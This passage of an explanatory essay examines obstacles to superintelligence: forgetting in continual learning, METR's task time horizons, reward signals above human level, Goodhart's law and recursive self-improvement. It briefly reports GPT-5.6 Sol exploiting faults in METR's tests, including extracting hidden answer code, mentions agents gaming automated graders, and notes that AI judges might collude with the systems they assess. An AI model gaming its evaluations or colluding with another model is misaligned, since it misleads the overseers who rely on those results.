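A network with two parameters is enough to show the cause. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learnt, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, that the input (1, 1) should give 2. If it is then trained only on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 0, w₁ falls to 0. w₂ stays at 1 because it has no effect on the output when the second input is 0. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but it outputs 1 for (1, 1). Setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would satisfy both facts, and training would reach that setting if the examples included both.

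Developers can therefore prevent much of the forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues updated language models this way, and the models performed about as well as ones retrained from scratch on all the data. When the new text resembled the old, a mix with 5 per cent old text was enough. Replay suits a company that updates its model every few months much better than an agent that should learn from a mistake it made this morning, because every update needs a training run and a supply of old data.

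Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. It got up to 89 per cent right on early tasks but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented the decline.

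### Context, notes and new weights

Developers can put new information into the model's context, the text it reads before it answers, instead of changing its parameters. Models used to handle long contexts badly. In a 2025 test called NoLiMa, the question and the relevant sentence shared almost no words, so the model couldn't search for a match. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99 per cent on short texts to 70 per cent on texts of 32,000 tokens. Models have improved quickly since then. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent on a test of finding one of eight similar items in a million tokens, compared with 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

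A million tokens is about 800,000 words, which would take a person 53 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That may be enough to learn how an unfamiliar office works, but a career's worth of experience would not fit. The model also loses everything it learnt in context when the next task starts with an empty context window.

Agents can keep more information by writing notes to files and reading them later. Anthropic reported in 2025 that combining such a memory with automatic deletion of stale material from the context improved an agent's results on an internal test by 39 per cent. Results depend heavily on what a system keeps, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. Human research fields also rely on external memory, such as journals, which preserve work after its authors die. But a physicist who has read a thousand papers has also acquired a feel for the subject that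 is hard to write down and pass on.

Changing the parameters during use could capture such skills, if the forgetting can be controlled. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and measured the damage to its general knowledge. Ordinary training of all the parameters cut its score on older questions by 89 per cent, and a popular method that trains a small add-on cut it by 71 per cent. They also tried a model with a large bank of memory slots, and updated only the slots used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learnt the new facts equally well, and its score on the older questions fell by 11 per cent.

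In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found a way to move knowledge from a model's context into its parameters. A copy of the model that can see a worked example teaches a copy that can't. The teacher's answers stay close to what the student would have written, so training changes the student less. In their experiments, one model learnt several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. In the same month, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training an open model on a single problem while the model was trying to solve it. The model improved the best known bound in one of Erdős's problems, but they were aiming for one excellent solution rather than a model that would be better at the next problem.

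All three remedies work to some extent, but none of these experiments covers anything like years of learning on the job, where thousands of small updates could add up to serious forgetting even if each does little harm.

### Whether errors compound

LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models have a deeper flaw, which better memory would not repair. A model writes one token after another, and each has some chance e of taking the answer off course. If these chances are independent and the model never recovers, the probability that an answer of n steps is right is

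(1 − e)ⁿ.

A model that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps will complete 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never. LeCun concludes that models of this kind are bound to fail at long tasks.

The weak assumption in this calculation is that the model never recovers from an error. If a model that errs on 1 per cent of steps immediately catches and fixes 90 per cent of its errors, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. But this only delays the decline, because the success rate is back to 37 per cent at 1,000 steps.

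An agent can do much better if it gets more than one chance to notice each mistake. Suppose it checks all its work at every step, and each check has just a 10 per cent chance of finding any given mistake still present. At the end of a long task, the average number of mistakes left is

0.01 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.09,

so the task succeeds about 91 per cent of the time, however long it is. A programmer who reruns all the tests after every change is in roughly this position. LeCun's formula still applies to mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and to mistakes the agent can't recognise. If one mistake in a hundred is of that kind, 10,000 steps succeed at most 37 per cent of the time.

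### How long a task models can finish

METR has measured how well agents cope with long tasks since it published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its testers first pay skilled people to do the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or computer security, and record how long the successful attempts take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

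P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a person, and h and b are numbers chosen to fit the agent's record. The agent has an even chance when t = h, so h is called its 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it is not the time the agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

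| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The table roughly agrees, since growth from 110 minutes to 40 hours in 17 months is one doubling every 3.8 months. From 2019 to early 2025 the doubling time was about seven months. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities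 (again)*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra passed that by September.

The individual time horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. The November update added longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

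A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons thus looks more impressive than it was, but recent models are well past that range.

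Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

### What the failures reveal

METR's data are also relevant to LeCun's argument, because his formula leaves out a model's ability to adapt to its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of the horizon mainly to improvements in that ability and in reliability.

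The pattern of failures doesn't fit the formula well. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips, with an even chance of success on each attempt, only about 3 per cent of tasks would have had the same result every time. GPT-5 therefore failed mainly because some tasks contained something it couldn't do, and shortening those tasks would have helped only if it removed the difficult part.

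Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the systems that run finished models.

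*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models, 133 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33.

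Part of the gap comes from how METR defines a task. Its human testers are new to each problem, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code, and the same job counts as longer on METR's scale. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. This could badly distort the 80 per cent figure, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, an agent that completed all the others would only just reach 80 per cent.

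These figures don't fit simple compounding either. If OpenAI's agents had a constant chance of failing per minute, 80 per cent success on 12-minute tasks would mean between 1 and 11 per cent success on tasks of two to four hours. They actually succeeded on 46 per cent, so length alone explains little of what limits agents in real work.

Judgement may explain more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on such work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. This is quick improvement from a low level on a task that can't be scored automatically.

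### Add to the method or replace it

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that agents should learn over months and years, mainly from the consequences of their own actions rather than from human text. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal to judge its actions against. He also doubts that imitating people is a good starting point. The models that produced 2026's mathematical results are evidence against that doubt, because they began by imitating human text and then improved through reinforcement learning. His criticism that such models don't keep learning while in use still stands.

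LeCun's alternative is a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions, so that a machine can plan by comparing possible futures. He wants it to predict an abstract summary of what will happen, because most details of a scene, such as the movement of every leaf, are unpredictable and irrelevant. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learnt this way from over a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm in unfamiliar rooms, and it moved new objects to the right place 65 to 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence for the method in robotics, but it doesn't show that language models can't acquire such a model. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, language models wrote the rules as a program and used it to plan, although those games are far simpler than a real kitchen.

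Sutskever takes a position between these two and the developers who expect to continue as before. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. He imagines a superintelligence more as an extremely able student than as a finished mind. Companies would put it to work, and it would learn each job by doing it. He expected such a learner to be 5 to 20 years away.

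Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a conversation with Patel in February 2026 that models may not need to learn on the job as people do, because broad training and a very long context might provide most of the same benefit. He also thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. Progress with long contexts supports his view. However, a long context helps a model learn a job only if the model can draw the right lessons from it, which is a much harder test than finding an item in a million tokens.

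In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities. The survey predates all the results of 2026. It also asked only about scaling, so researchers who expect transformers with a good memory to succeed could have given the same answer as those who want to start from scratch. Opinion was still divided in November 2026, when the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

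Measuring improvement on the job would make the dispute easier to settle. A test could give an agent and a new employee the same work for a year and compare how much each had improved since the first week. If notes and long contexts let the agent improve as much as the employee, current methods would be enough for this kind of learning.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure how much new ideas have improved AI by comparing the computation that old and new methods need to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a more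 recent estimate of about sixfold a year. They multiply a conservative threefold gain by growth in hardware and spending, and conclude that effective computation grows about tenfold a year.

These rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlap. Even with published estimates for changes they didn't test, the total at small scale was below 100, far below 22,000.

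They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these measurements imply that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. The 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and text reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes by a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

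The result is extrapolated far beyond their largest network, which had 29 million parameters, so a small error in how quickly the LSTM improves with scale would change it considerably. They also didn't test changes in training data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than better recipes in small models. But the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale comes directly from the experiments. It conflicts with the 2024 estimate, which treated such effects as negligible, and with the view of Genewein and colleagues that efficiency comes mostly from many small changes.

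If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a measured rate of progress can be misleading. If developers stopped inventing anything and only trained larger transformers each year, the transformers' efficiency would seem to grow rapidly when measured against LSTMs, because their advantage over LSTMs increases with scale, but it wouldn't grow at all when measured against the previous year's transformers.

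*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequence with a deliberately extreme formula,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. If A and T are both 100, then C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too, so better algorithms, including any that AI researchers invent, would have to wait for larger computers. The paper also offers a more hopeful reading, which is that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they knew their computers were about to grow. If growth stopped, they could look for other kinds of improvement. Anthropic's progress in 2026 with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that such improvements exist.

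The history of the transformer partly supports both sides of the dispute about replacement. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from replacing one design with another, which fits Sutskever's call for new ideas. But the transformer kept next-token prediction and the usual way of adjusting parameters, so the replacement was only partial. The transformer also looked much less impressive in small experiments than at scale. A better learning algorithm could therefore already have been published, with test results too ordinary for anyone to pay for a large training run.

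## Training signals above the human level

Any learning algorithm needs a signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones in order to improve a model. In pretraining that signal comes from text that people wrote, and in reinforcement learning it comes from a score. Experts can supply both the text and the scores up to their own level, but often not above it. A chess master can't reliably tell which of two moves by a much stronger program is better, and a doctor ranking two treatment plans from a superhuman system might well prefer the worse one.

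On a verifiable task, such as writing a formal proof, a computer can reliably check the result, so the score stays correct however good the model becomes. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research question or running a company, has no such check, so the score has to come from someone's judgement or from consequences that may take years to appear.

### Learning without a human judge

AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how a system can pass the human level when the rules do the judging. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training then repeats a loop:

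1. Before each move, the program searches. It plays out many continuations, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that have led to promising positions, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. The program chooses a move from π. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
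3. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, it reduces (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), where the sum runs over the possible moves a.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

The search improves on the network because it looks ahead. Suppose the network gives a certain capture a probability of 60 per cent, and the search finds that it loses the queen three moves later. The search then concentrates on other moves, so π might give the capture only 5 per cent, and the network learns to give captures of that kind a lower probability. In later games the search can look deeper because it no longer wastes time on them. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, a 2023 paper, adds that the forecasts must be accurate enough for the search to find better moves. Training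 on real results makes them accurate.

AlphaZero was stronger than the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. The fully trained program played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it also discovered the most popular human openings by itself.

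AlphaZero had two advantages that most learners lack. The rules of the game determine the winner at any level of play, and AlphaZero played against a copy of itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and wins never became too rare to learn from. Mathematics offers only the first advantage. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's training loop to proofs that the checker Lean can verify. Each move is a step in a proof and subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

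AlphaProof had no opponent to play against, so it needed an enormous supply of problems. A language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Even wrong translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. By the end of training, it solved about 30 per cent of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a very short search. Earlier versions could not match this even with far longer searches. The network had learnt much of what it previously needed search to find. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 have gone far beyond competition problems.

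### How little a score teaches

Even a perfectly reliable score carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is at most one bit, when p is one half. A result that is almost certain in advance tells the learner almost nothing.

Rare success also hampers the usual training methods, which compare several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. The last column of this table gives the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure.

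| Chance of success | Bits per result | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 99.2% |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.8% |

A learner that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would gain about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) from seeing a correct answer, almost 900 times what it gains on average from a score. A model in pretraining sees the correct answer at every token, whereas an agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets one result. Toby Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning on long tasks can provide less than one bit per million tokens written, and about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. He stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn.

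In practice, reinforcement learning works much better than you would expect from these numbers, and models often improve noticeably after as few as ten updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation. Most of the information in a text concerns details that don't matter for the task, such as the exact choice of words, while all the information in a score is about success. A few bits of this information are enough if the model can already almost do the task, but not if it has to learn a language from scratch, which is why this kind of training needs a strong pretrained model.

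A system could therefore advance far beyond the human level by this method only if it could learn each new skill by building on those it already had. Longer tasks also slow progress. An agent that spends a month on each project gets one result a month. Developers could run 1,000 copies at once and collect 1,000 results, but they would still have to wait a month before using the lessons from them.

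### Making the signal richer

One remedy is partial credit. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained a small model to sort words into categories, and scored its answers by how close they were in meaning to a "parent" model's answers. The average score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. When only exact matches counted, the score stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts. But the partial-credit score is highest when the model matches its parent, so it can't reward the model for doing better than the parent.

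Developers can also adjust the difficulty of the problems. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model make eight attempts at each programming task. If only one or two succeeded, the model tried again from partway through a successful attempt. If six or seven succeeded, it tried again from partway through a failed one. Both changes moved the success rate towards one half. A model with 14 billion parameters reached the best score of ordinary training in half the time, and a larger model did so in about two thirds of the time.

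The method needs at least one success to learn from. For problems that AlphaProof could not solve, it generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those. This raised its success rate on two sets of hard problems by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone. A proof checker can verify proofs of the variants as easily as proofs of the original, but on an open-ended task, someone or something must also judge the answers to each easier version.

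Where no checker exists, developers can train a grader. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and that model then scores millions of attempts. The standard formula for such comparisons is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much better A is and β is how strongly the judges respond to a difference in quality. If Δ = 0.1 and β = 1, people prefer A 52.5 per cent of the time. If Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, they do so equally often. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a nearly even vote may therefore mean that the answers are about equally good or that the judges were not paying attention. The same would happen if the judges paid full attention but could not understand the better answer. Collecting more votes from them would measure the 52.5 per cent more precisely without revealing which explanation is right.

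Human judgement of difficult work is noisy even when the work is at the human level. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same subset of that year's submissions. The committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A grader trained on such decisions might average out some of the noise, but it would also learn any mistakes that most reviewers share.

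### The Goodhart argument

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without any cheating. Suppose a model's score is its true ability plus an unrelated error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If developers train 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score, its score will be about 4.6 points above average, but half of that gain will be error, so its ability will be only about 2.3 points above average.

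Faults in the grader make things worse. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault, and only such candidates can get full marks. A developer who picks the best of ten candidates will choose one that exploits the fault about 1 per cent of the time, while a developer who picks the best of 10,000 will almost always do so. A fixed measure therefore becomes less trustworthy as developers optimise harder for it. AI agents have already gamed automated graders.

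Reed uses Goodhart's law to argue that AI systems improving one another inside a data centre would not quickly become superintelligent:

1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
2. Practice requires a signal that distinguishes success from failure at the real task.
3. For most tasks outside programming, only the outside world provides that signal, through customers, voters or opponents.
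4. AI researchers confined to a data centre would have to rely on tests that stand in for the real task.
5. They would therefore raise test scores without gaining the corresponding abilities, and would only appear to approach superintelligence.

Reed calls this outcome a "Goodhart Singularity". His example is an AI system designing a successor to be better at becoming president of the United States, when it can measure that skill only with a test. He compares such a system to himself preparing for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy alone for weeks, and his plans prove worthless within minutes of meeting other players.

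Tests sometimes fail this badly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The first step of Reed's argument is the weakest, because skills can carry over from one task to another, as they do when pilots train in simulators. Reed's evidence for this step is that AI abilities are very uneven, and that engineers spend about a week building each practice environment to correct a single failure. He admits that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises, but thinks AI companies would have demonstrated stronger generalisation by now. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked whether models trained mostly on games and code might learn to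 do well where data are hard to collect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects slower change, agreed that this was worth watching for. If it happens, Reed's argument will be much weaker.

Genewein and colleagues call a related difficulty the "Evaluation Problem". To guide a system beyond the human level, developers need tests that give frequent numerical feedback, cover general ability, and still work when no person can match the system. People design automated graders for behaviour they expect, but a more capable system is more likely to behave in ways that nobody expected.

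Genewein and colleagues suggest two approaches. The first is to automate the creation of tests, for instance by having one AI system set problems for another or by making systems compete. Competition keeps getting harder as the systems improve, but winning may require only a narrow skill. The second is to judge systems by their progress on broad goals such as scientific discovery. This would test general ability better, but results would be rare and noisy, so systems would learn slowly. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general superhuman intelligence.

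### Whether the gap is growing

If training signals matter this much, AI should improve faster on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two. They base this largely on an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial data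 sets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with OpenAI's own agent software on one of the questions, failed in much the same way.

The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. More importantly, results from a single summer can't show that a gap is *growing*. Some later evidence fits the claim. For example, even the strongest models failed when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. But METR saw clear progress within a year when it asked models to design tests of AI, so open-ended work is improving too. The gap is real, but nobody has shown that it is growing, because there is no common scale for comparing the two rates of improvement.

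Some messy tasks have a clear endpoint. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed avoidable human help once, when it forgot where some credentials were stored. This is evidence against the idea that agents always fail outside tidy test environments. It is weaker evidence about research, where success is harder to judge because a finished paper can still be worthless.

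*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes a different explanation for the unevenness. Some mental functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking or changing one's approach, influence what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour. If so, models could learn little about these functions from text and scores. The agents' failure to abandon dead ends fits this proposal, but a lack of practice would explain it equally well. Recordings of brain activity might supply the missing signal, but data sets large enough for training don't exist, and the recordings would show how people think rather than how to think better.

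### Experiments that take fixed time

Claims about the physical world ultimately have to be tested by experiment. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system could propose a new biological mechanism at digital speed but would have to confirm it at the speed of chemical reactions and growing organisms. Running experiments in parallel helps only if they don't depend on one another. If a treatment needs five six-month rounds of testing, each designed from the results of the last, the work takes two and a half years no matter how many laboratories take part.

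Simulation can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one candidate drug in 10,000 works, and a laboratory can test 100 a year. It would need about a century, on average, to find one that works. Now suppose a simulation passes 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 1 per cent of those that don't. About one in 112 of the drugs that pass works, so by testing only those, the laboratory would find one in a little over a year, on average. It would still have to wait for the final test to finish.

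A simulation can be this accurate only where scientists know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to calculate their consequences. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone could simulate a new organism precisely enough over long periods. Goodhart's law also applies here, because a system that searches for designs that score highly in the simulation will tend to find ones that exploit the simulation's errors. Researchers would have to keep correcting the simulation with real measurements.

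Some delays come from institutions. Clinical trials take years partly because of regulation and the need to protect patients, and Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents more drug testing by computer. Better rules could shorten these delays, but a side effect that takes five years to appear in patients still couldn't be observed sooner.

### Judging is often easier than doing

The most general reply to these worries is that people can often recognise a good result they could not have produced. A patient, for example, can tell that the pain has stopped without knowing any medicine. Human judges can therefore reward performance above their own level wherever success is obvious once it happens. This helps less when a good answer and a bad one look alike for years, as two economic policies might.

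AI systems can also help to judge research. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents submit drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that human experts later raised. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats. The AI systems were thus better at criticising research than at doing it. Developers might train future models on such criticism, but the reviewers would have to grade how bad each draft was, because rejecting every draft doesn't distinguish better ones from worse ones.

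In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. A person who can't assess a 300-page argument might be able to check one step of it while AI systems check the rest. This works best where the quality of the whole depends on the quality of its parts, as in a proof. It works less well for a research plan, because every step can be sound even if the question isn't worth asking.

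An AI judge may share the blind spots of the system it assesses, or cooperate with it. But there is some evidence that AI systems can police one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which some agents, unprompted, objected to other agents' cheating and tried to alert the organisers, though they had no power to stop it. People would still need to check even reliable AI judges against real outcomes from time to time, and for open-ended work those outcomes can arrive long after the next model has been trained.

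## Whether AI research by AI could remove the obstacles

Several obstacles to superintelligence are gaps in knowledge. Nobody knows a method that learns a job from as little experience as a person needs, or a reliable way to score open-ended work that exceeds human ability. If AI systems could do AI research, they might find such methods, and each discovery might make them better at finding the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own improvement and others only for a loop that runs without people. AI already contributes to its own improvement, but it is still unclear whether the loop can keep progress accelerating without ever more people and computers.

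### Good's argument

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps.

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. It designs machines better than people do, so it can design one better than itself.
3. Each of its successors can do the same.
4. So machine intelligence explodes.

Step 1 assumes that people have built something far beyond themselves, so the argument doesn't show how they would get past the obstacles. Modern versions start earlier, with AI that matches human AI researchers. Step 2 is reasonable if the human designers left room for improvement, since the machine is a better designer than they were.

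Step 4 does not follow from the other steps. If the first improvement adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Chalmers adds a premise to fill this gap, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Only evidence can show whether anything like that is true, and economists have a model for working out which evidence to look for.

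### When the loop accelerates

The economist Charles Jones devised the model in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to AI. Let A be the level of software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given ability. Its proportional growth rate is

g = R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is smaller. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has doubled.

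With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to A, for instance because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives g = A^(λ−β), which increases with A only if λ/β is greater than 1. Researchers often call this ratio r.

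Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, so that r is 2, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months, and A reaches infinity in the formula after about 41 months. If β is 2, so that r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months. Real growth cannot reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend any such curve into an S shape long before that, though they say nobody knows where it would bend.

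Researchers can estimate r from history. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that each has roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of 1. But the published estimates of software progress that the paper lists range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put r between 0.4 and 2.1 if effort triples.

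In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from evidence of this kind that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden then used a central estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In their simulations, automated research had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Forethought, which published both studies, has since acknowledged the serious problem that some algorithms help only in larger training runs. If progress would be half as fast without growth in those runs, r is half as large, so the central estimate would fall to 0.6 and the loop would slow down.

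### Whether ideas are becoming too hard to find

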